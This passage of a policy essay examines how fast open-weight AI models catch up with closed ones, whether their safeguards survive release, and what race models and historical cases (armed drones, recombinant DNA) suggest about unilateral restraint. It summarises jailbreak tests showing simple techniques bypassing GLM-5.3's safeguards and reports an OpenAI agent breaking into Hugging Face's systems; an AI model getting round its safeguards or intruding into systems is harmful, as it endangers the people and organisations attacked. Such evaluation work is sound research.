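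This model supports an argument for applying rules to the leading laboratories first. If the few richest laboratories reach dangerous capabilities before others do, rules that bind only them will cover everyone who has the newest capabilities. Pilz and colleagues expect this to work only for a time, because actors outside the rules later gain the same capabilities.

Real followers have caught up much faster than the company in the example. In January 2026, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives it a score of 148 on its general index, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing power to train as GPT-5.

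If algorithms had improved at the rate seen in image recognition, they would have needed more than two and a half years to produce a saving that large. Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and both scores have wide margins of error. Even so, the difference suggests that algorithms for language models have improved faster, or that followers have learned from the leaders through the other channels.

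Published weights shorten the wait further. Once somebody with a larger budget publishes a model, the hobbyists only have to pay to run it, instead of waiting six years until they can afford to train their own.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Recent headline estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind closed models, which are available only through their developers, in capability. All of them are based on the time between a closed model reaching a given level on a test and an open model reaching a similar one.

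*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for general ability, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, used a cybersecurity index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen tests. Most of these tests measure how well a model can write exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The GLM models in the table come from the Chinese company Z.ai.

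| Estimate | Tests | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 3 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April 2026) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
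| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attack on a company's network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different end dates. Raschka's figure was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. Lee and Barry also counted up to the time of their analysis, although the closed models in their comparison were only four to five months old when Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 in August. AISI instead counted from one model's release to the other's.

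An open model can also score between two closed ones, so the measured lag depends on which closed model it is compared with. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on the cybersecurity index, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 and 162 for GPT-5.5. The lag is about seven months counting from GPT-5.4 and about six counting from GPT-5.5. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

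Raschka measures the lag from the release of the first closed model to equal or beat the open one, which tends to give a shorter lag. By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, treats the same release as the point when open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was by then more than a year old.

The choice of tests may affect the measured lag even more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not.

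The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found a possible example in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private CAISI programming test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Easy tests can hide a gap between models. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 98.6% and 99.5% on one set of advanced high school mathematics problems, but 21% and 57% on a test of exploit writing.

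CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general ability and four in cybersecurity. Hacking ability therefore doesn't always spread more slowly than general ability, although the table might suggest that it does.

These estimates count from the date a closed model was released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would mean that more time had passed since anyone first had the capability. But AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

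The lag doesn't seem to be shrinking steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In *Prediction*, Dborin discussed a trend line in which the lag reached zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka put it at 93 days.

In cybersecurity, open models' lag behind the leading models fell from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven in July 2026. It has broadly held since then, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks. Open models had therefore become much better at hacking but had not moved closer to the leaders since July.

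Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western security agencies that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be kept from malicious users. That is probably right about any particular ability, though a lag of several months still gives defenders time to prepare. Several months is very little time for a rule to spread, since the American states in Walker's study took many years to copy one another.

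### Whether safeguards come with the capability

The nonprofit SaferAI tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse dangerous tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them and was only a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

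CAISI's results are a little more favourable to Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that weren't openly malicious, so an attacker who didn't reveal their purpose would face few refusals. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

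Stronger refusals would have given only limited protection, because people who run downloadable weights on their own computers can remove the safeguards. The developer can't monitor what they do or withdraw the model. The research group Far.ai also found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the companies can fix such weaknesses for every user.

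Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. At first it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic had done something similar in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. Z.ai may have copied Anthropic, or both companies may have reacted to the same danger.

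Z.ai then published the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's findings on the previous model make their results easier to believe. An open-weight developer can restrict access before it publishes the weights, but it can't keep the controls that a closed developer has after release.

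A developer could instead leave material about cyberattacks out of a model's training. Users then can't get that knowledge from the model by switching off its refusals, although someone with enough skill and data could train the model on it. The model would also be less useful to people defending their own systems. AISI lists training as one stage at which developers can reduce the risks of open-weight models, but thinks no current approach guarantees safety.

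### Reasons to use open-weight models

The open-weight models that AISI tested, both Chinese, were much cheaper to run than closed models of similar ability. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In a similar comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A company that will only use an American open-weight model has to settle for a less capable one. Raschka found that the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

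A company that runs its own copy of any downloaded model has to do the monitoring that the developer of a closed model would do, and the downloaded model's developer can't check whether the company does it.

Open-weight models also have benefits that closed models can't easily match. A hospital, for example, can run one without sending patients' data to an outside company. AISI adds that users can adapt these models to their own tasks, that the developer can't change or withdraw them, and that some safety research requires access to the weights.

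Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues for openness and gives examples of what people have built. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is making speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava leaves where there is no signal.

Open models can also help with defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agent broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told TechCrunch that this was overstated, because hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

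Papadatos objects to publishing dangerous capabilities, but that objection need not apply to all open models. A model that only recognises cassava disease would not help a hacker. Deciding whether to publish a general model like GLM-5.2 is harder, because the skill that helped Hugging Face defend itself can also help an attacker.

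## How less careful users can undo the work of careful ones

A company can keep the safeguards on its copy of a downloadable AI model, but that doesn't stop a criminal from removing them from another copy and using it to attack a hospital. The company may also drop its own safeguards if a rival skips them, charges less and takes its customers.

A careful company can hold out against a rival for a while by accepting lower profits, but it cannot stop a criminal from misusing another copy of the model by being careful with its own.

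### The lowest dyke

How much harm a careless minority can do depends on how individual efforts combine. Economists traditionally assumed that they add up. If several factories share a river, a factory that cuts its waste by two tonnes instead of one makes up for a neighbour that cuts none. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes cases where only the smallest contribution counts. In its example, the residents of a low island each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes over the lowest dyke and floods everybody, however high the others are.

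Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, showed that a larger group does better when the outcome depends on everyone's total effort and worse when it depends on the lowest effort, provided people differ in how hard they find it to be careful. This is because a larger group is more likely to include both someone who finds care easy and someone who finds it hard. When a technology spreads from three rich laboratories to many poorer ones, most of the newcomers probably find care hard.

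A low dyke also discourages the other residents from building higher. If one resident's dyke is a metre high, adding a second metre to anyone else's achieves nothing, so careful residents have a reason to match careless ones. Hirshleifer was more hopeful, because residents who build nothing flood their own homes and so can't leave the work to others. He thought this explained why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters. But it only helps if everyone wants to prevent the harm, and a criminal with a hacking tool wants to cause it.

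### The chance of at least one disaster

Hirshleifer later described cases between these extremes, in which every contribution counts but the lowest count most. Accidents with a hazardous technology are often like this, since one careless user makes a disaster more likely without making it certain. If each of *n* actors independently has a chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given period, the chance of at least one disaster is

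1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The chance that one actor avoids a disaster is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* actors do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, the risk of at least one disaster is 5.9% with three actors and 34.6% with 21, even though no actor has become less careful.

Now suppose that 15 of the 21 adopt a practice that halves their risk. The table shows how the total depends on the other six.

| Risk for each of the 15 adopters | Risk for each of the six others | Chance of at least one disaster |
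|---|---|---|
| 2% (before they adopt) | 2% | 34.6% |
| 1% | 2% | 23.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 54.3% |
| 0% | 10% | 46.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 36.8% |

Even with 71% coverage and no especially careless actors, the total risk is 23.8%, four times what it was when three actors had the technology and none of them used the practice. If the six non-adopters each run a 10% risk, the adopters can't make up for it, because eliminating their own risk completely would lower the total by only seven percentage points. Halving the risk from each of those six would lower it by more than 17 points, so a careful actor with money to spend on safety might reduce the total risk more by spending it on the careless actors' safety than on its own.

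These figures depend on the actors failing independently. If all 21 ran the same software and a single flaw would make them all fail together, the chance of at least one disaster would be only 2%, but there would be 21 disasters at once. Accidents can also make the remaining actors more careful, as happened after Three Mile Island. The formula is therefore more reliable for showing that risk rises with the number of actors than for forecasting how likely a disaster is.

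### The most optimistic actor decides

Well-meaning people can cause the same problem. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the rabbits as an example of what they call the unilateralist's curse. Each of several people can take an action that affects everybody. All want the best for everybody, and each acts if they estimate the action's value to be above zero. Because the estimates contain random errors, the person with the highest estimate decides for the whole group, even if the average estimate is accurate.

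Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person would go ahead by mistake 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50%, and with 21 it is 97%. Publishing the weights of a powerful AI model fits this description well, because one developer's release undoes much of what the others achieved by holding back.

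Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should demand stronger evidence before they act. In one version of their model, a person in a group of two should act only if their estimate of the action's value is above 0.54, and a person in a group of four only if it is above 1. Alternatively, the group could vote. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that the problem arises for naive actors, who don't learn from other people's restraint. For example, someone who notices that 20 others could have published but didn't should consider whether those people know of a reason not to.

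The same reasoning applies to refusals. If a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it, the most pessimistic government decides for all of them.

One objection is that mavericks have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends this objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past were perhaps too deferential for other reasons, which made a bias towards acting alone a useful correction. The objection seems weakest for irreversible actions, such as releasing rabbits into the wild or publishing model weights.

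### When a careless actor harms mainly itself

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects to the island example because a careful resident can build a dyke around their own land instead of relying on the neighbours. If two people each own half of a square island, the careful one needs a dyke three times as long as the island's side, instead of twice as long. That costs 50% more, but it protects the careful owner's land even if the neighbour neglects theirs.

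A careless actor harms mainly itself when the damage stays close to where it happens, or when others have the means to protect themselves. A clinic that lets software prescribe drugs without proper checks endangers its own patients, not those of other clinics. The early adopter then gets the full benefit of its care even if few others follow, and carelessness may decline as careless actors lose money or customers.

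Careful users can partly protect themselves from hacking. A hospital can repair its own software, but it has to pay for this and keep up with the attackers. Nobody has a similar defense against a pandemic. Most defenses also fail to protect careful companies' reputations from the mistakes of others in their industry, as nuclear utilities and chemical companies found.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition erodes care. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

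A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely whenever the team wins, which costs it the same small amount divided by *n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

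*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. A high *μ* raises safety because skill then matters more than corner-cutting, while more teams and more enmity lower it. Armstrong and his co-authors also calculated what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas with *μ* set at 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
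|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Each figure is the chance that the race ends in disaster. Knowledge raises this chance because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, which it would have no particular reason to do otherwise. Published estimates that open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones provide this kind of knowledge.

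These patterns have exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, a race can be safer if teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 0.5, for example, the risk is 67% instead of 78%. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

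### Cheaper safety, faster racing

Competition may cancel out the benefit of a breakthrough in safety research. People often take more risk when an activity becomes safer, which is called risk compensation, and rivalry strengthens the temptation. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and others, explains that a breakthrough makes an AI system of any given power safer, so companies can build a more powerful system at the same level of risk as before. Competition may push them to do so until the whole safety gain is gone.

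In some versions of the model, the breakthrough even raises total risk. The group considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires quite restrictive assumptions. Safety research also helps reliably when companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, since they can't compensate by making them more powerful. A small improvement may therefore do more good among reckless companies than among moderately careful ones.

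Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model a similar race between three laboratories. The chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, a figure Gan took from a published scenario. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept to the same pace, the chance would fall to 63%. But in the model, the laboratories respond by raising the share of their computing power used to make AI more capable from 50% to 61%. The chance then falls only to 66%, so the faster pace cancels about a quarter of the safety gain.

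Gan also calculated that if one careful laboratory almost stops its research into more capable AI, the other two slow down somewhat, from 50% to 35%, rather than speeding up to take advantage. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, while a rule that held all three to the same limit would bring it down to 6%. Restraint by one laboratory therefore achieves only 27% of the reduction that the common rule would.

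Sharing can have the opposite effect from the one in Armstrong's model. Gan argues that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Knowing that a rival is close encourages a laboratory to race, but it has no reason to race if it already has everything the rival knows. Actual releases are late and incomplete, so they provide only part of this benefit, and they also reach people outside the race.

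All these numbers follow from assumptions about how much the laboratories value winning. They can't tell us whether real companies behave this way.

### Players, aircraft and AI companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple race game in pairs. Each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

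The data did not support either of the researchers' predictions: that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would matter. On further analysis, the researchers found that a player whose opponent had just made an unsafe choice had nearly twice the odds of making one next, other things being equal.

The evidence is weaker for the finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title. Being behind was associated with more unsafe development only among players who had previously played safely, and the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players also risked only their own winnings, and people might be more or less careful when the harm would fall on others.

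Theory suggests that a laggard's behaviour depends on how hostile the race is. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that trails a moderately hostile rival doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. A laggard is dangerous when it is close behind a bitter enemy.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) traces the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 to competition with Airbus. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing chose to modify its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, because this was faster and cheaper and would spare airlines expensive simulator training. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor. On both flights that sensor gave faulty data, and the pilots couldn't override the software.

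Airbus doesn't seem to have compromised on safety, but its lead alone put pressure on Boeing. An early adopter's standards can therefore be at risk even if all its rivals are careful. Barkett and colleagues chose cases that ended in disaster and that investigators had documented thoroughly, so they can't say how often competition weakens safety standards.

AI companies face the same pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies may lose customers to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing. It adds that there is little evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long run. Anthropic loosened a commitment in its own safety policy in 2026, partly because its competitors hadn't made the same one.

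### Pollution havens

Economists have spent decades testing whether strict environmental rules drive factories to places with weak ones, known as pollution havens. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution control costs had risen most. For the average industry, though, the rise attributed to these costs was only about 10% of the total growth in trade.

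When work is easy to move, a safety rule in one country can lead to serious harm in another. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, which mainly affected plants that recycle batteries. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that lead levels fell sharply near the American plants and that exports of used batteries to Mexico rose. Babies born within two miles of Mexican recycling plants then had worse health at birth than those born slightly farther away.

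Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?*, found that emissions of major air pollutants from American factories fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output grew, mainly because factories polluted less in making the same products. The departure of the dirtiest industries did not cause most of the drop, since it would have changed the mix of products much more.

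Some firms move to escape strict rules, but fewer than opponents of the rules tend to predict. Small American cities often made a similar mistake about smoking rules. This is mildly encouraging for early adopters, though a team of programmers or a file of model weights is easier to move than a steelworks. Customers can also go elsewhere. When the United States restricted sales of armed drones, some governments bought them from China instead.

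### When safety sells

Safety sometimes brings in business, although race models usually assume that it slows competitors down or costs them money. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and customers favoured restaurants with good grades. They also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed that this result doesn't hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across southern California just before the change, and nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading saw the same fall.

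The restaurants improved in the ways customers could see. Competition is likely to raise standards when buyers can judge a product's safety and would themselves be harmed if it were unsafe. An airline passenger or a bank choosing an AI system would be harmed, and good independent tests might let them judge the safety. But no buyer will pay much extra to protect strangers from an engineered virus.

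The trade-off between safety and performance can also change over time. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) shows that cheaper computing power could make AI development either safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more computing power. If research makes a system both more reliable and more useful, a company can be careful and still compete. Nuclear operators are partly in this position, since they sell more electricity when they avoid emergencies.

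Rivals don't always race, even when care is costly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels of danger, they may race or slow down together, depending on what each expects the other to do. In that range, an early adopter might lead both to slow down by showing that it is willing to wait.

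In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster relative to their profits want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, so a firm that waits needs its rival to be able to see that it is waiting. When firms can't observe each other properly, each holds out hoping the other will give up first, and the technology keeps advancing in the meantime.

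## Drones, biological research and ozone-depleting gases

Models and laboratory games provide only indirect evidence of how rivals respond to a careful actor, but for some older technologies there is a historical record. Some governments or scientists held back before most others on armed drones, genetic engineering and the gases that thin the ozone layer. Few drone sellers followed the American example, but most of the world's chemical makers eventually stopped producing the gases.

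### Why the United States held back drones

The United States first used an armed drone in combat in November 2001. By the end of 2010, only Israel and the United Kingdom also had them. The United States used armed drones heavily itself but limited its sales of them because of an agreement about missiles.

The United States and six other governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It now has 35 members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the regime is voluntary, and each member applies the guidelines through its own export laws. The strictest guidelines cover Category I, which includes any missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members accept "a strong presumption to deny"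 such exports and may never export factories for making them.

The thresholds were based on nuclear missiles, not drones. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the American defence think tank CSIS, traces them to a Pentagon working group in 1983. An adviser from a nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state could build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The 300 km threshold came from the Korean peninsula, the smallest theatre in which planners expected such missiles. The regime covered drones because in 1987 most were one-way targets for missile tests or short-range scouts, which resembled missiles more than aircraft.

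Members also agreed not to undercut one another, so if one refuses to sell an item, the others are supposed to refuse too. But the agreement covers only members, and China isn't one. China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and says the drones it exports fall just below the Category I limits. The CH-4B, one of its most popular models, carries 345 kg.

### China and Turkey fill the gap

*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) counted 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, according to Al Majalla's reprint of the full article, while the United States exported armed drones only to France. Nine of China's 11 customers were not democracies when they first acquired the weapons.

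The same three political scientists tested this pattern more formally in *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022). They followed countries from 1994 to 2019 to see which sought and obtained armed drones. Until 2010, a country's type of government made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek and obtain them, which the researchers attribute to China's entry into the market. Security threats such as terrorism also contributed, and countries that wanted status were more likely to seek drones.

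The result for the earlier period is weak evidence about who could obtain drones, because only three countries had them and all three were democracies. The explanation for the later period is more convincing. Democratic allies of the United States could rarely buy drones from it, and China was willing to sell to governments the United States had turned down. Breaking Defense's *China's Eating Up US Drone Market; U.S. Troops At Risk* (2018) reports that Jordan, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates turned to China after American refusals. China also agreed to build a drone factory in Saudi Arabia, the kind of export the regime forbids most firmly for Category I systems.

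The American conditions on use didn't spread with the technology. A 2015 policy required buyers to obey international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. The United States could cut off spare parts and ammunition if they broke these terms, and at one point even France needed American permission to deploy the drones it had bought. China imposed fewer restrictions. In 2016 the United States persuaded more than forty governments to sign a short, nonbinding declaration on responsible exports and use, but China did not sign.

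Turkey has since overtaken China in sales of armed drones. The Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 69 sales by China, Turkey and the United States from 2018 to September 2023. Turkey made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%, so American conditions applied to roughly one sale in twelve.

*States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, lists 54 countries that had larger reusable armed drones by November 2026. The group had counted 48 in March 2025, in *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). Since the start of 2021, 24 countries have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey.

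Some of the new owners of drones have killed many civilians. A Nigerian strike in December 2023 killed at least 85 people at a religious festival, and a strike on a crowded market in Niger killed 17 in January 2026. American conditions might not have prevented these deaths, since armed forces can hit the wrong people by accident, but the conditions would have given an outside government some way to respond.

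### Whether restraint bought time

The American refusals probably delayed some countries by several years, but the delay is hard to measure. Turkey asked for armed Predators in 2008. According to *Turkey*, a profile by the British defence institute RUSI, the United States offered only unarmed drones, and Turkey began developing its own. Its armed Bayraktar TB2 entered service in 2016.

In February 2015 the press reported that the United States had rejected Jordan's request for unarmed Predators. By about 2016 Jordan was said to have two armed CH-4Bs from China, and RUSI's *Jordan* treats the purchase as a likely result of the refusal. The Chinese drones couldn't easily share data with Jordan's Western equipment, and the air force was soon unhappy with them. In 2019 only one of Iraq's CH-4s was working. These buyers still got drones despite American restraint, but they ended up with worse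 ones because of it.

Countries can wait years for drones even when the United States approves them, so a refusal doesn't necessarily cause all of the delay that follows it. The United States approved armed Reapers for Italy in 2015, but budget problems and political opposition held them up, and they became operational only in late 2023. Turkey might also have waited years for Predators if the United States had approved them.

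Experts disagree about the overall effect. Breaking Defense quotes a 2018 report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which concluded that the regime had limited the spread of large drones until sellers outside it "significantly eroded" that effect. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* argues that American limits did not significantly slow the spread, because buyers could go to China or Israel. CSIS thinks the controls slowed or reversed missile programmes in several countries, including Iraq, South Africa and Brazil, but encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build up their own drone industries.

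These views are easier to reconcile if they apply to different periods. In the 2000s there were few other sellers, so an American refusal to sell could delay a country in getting drones. Once China was exporting, a refusal mostly changed where the country bought them. The delay also had a drawback, because Turkey used it to become a supplier, and it now sells to many more countries than the United States does.

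### Loosening the rules

In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat some Category I drones that fly slower than 800 km an hour as if they belonged to the less restricted Category II. American manufacturers had lobbied for such a change for years, according to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020). The Biden administration kept the policy. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that this could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

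Supporters argue that if other countries will buy drones anyway, it is better for them to buy drones with American conditions attached. This argument depends on American sales replacing Chinese and Turkish ones. CNAS found that the United States rarely exported armed drones even after the 2020 change, so the rules may not have been the main obstacle. Price is a likely alternative explanation. Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six Turkish TB2s with weapons, training and maintenance, while Germany is paying €1.9 billion for eight American SeaGuardians. The aircraft and the packages are very different, but the TB2 is the obvious choice for a poor country that wants an armed drone.

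The Congressional Research Service cites Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, who warned in 2018 that weaker rules for drones could make it easier to justify weaker rules for missiles. An early adopter that unilaterally reinterprets its own rule twice in five years also gives other members a precedent for doing the same.

### Armed groups

The regime's thresholds are almost irrelevant to the drones most armed groups use. Even the TB2 carries only 55 kg, about a ninth of the Category I limit, and a commercial drone that drops a grenade carries far less. Rebels in Myanmar used online instructions and ordered parts from China, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. The site reports that the number of non-state groups that carried out at least one drone attack rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, and the number of states using drones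 rose from 16 to 40.

*What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, gives a larger figure because it covers several years. It counts 469 groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Some groups get military drones from a government, as Hezbollah and the Houthis have from Iran. In November 2024 al-Shabaab, a Somali insurgent group, seized a crashed TB2 drone.

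Insurgents also learn drone tactics from wars elsewhere. Daily Sabah's *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026) describes methods from Ukraine appearing in Africa, and Nate Allen argues in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (2026) that easier access to drones has given non-state groups there an advantage. Tactics have spread between continents within a few years, but there is still no binding agreement dedicated to armed drones, according to *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

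### Asilomar and the rules for genetic engineering

Scientists were more successful at spreading their own rules for genetic engineering. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Some worried that a common gut bacterium with added genes might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

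In February 1975, about 140 people, more than a third of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Their summary statement recommended matching the precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead on an open bench, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets and controlled airflow. They also recommended biological containment, which meant using bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and advised postponing a few experiments.

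The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its grants, so they applied to most academic laboratories at once. They didn't bind private companies, and Congress considered several bills to change that but passed none. Most companies said they would comply voluntarily.

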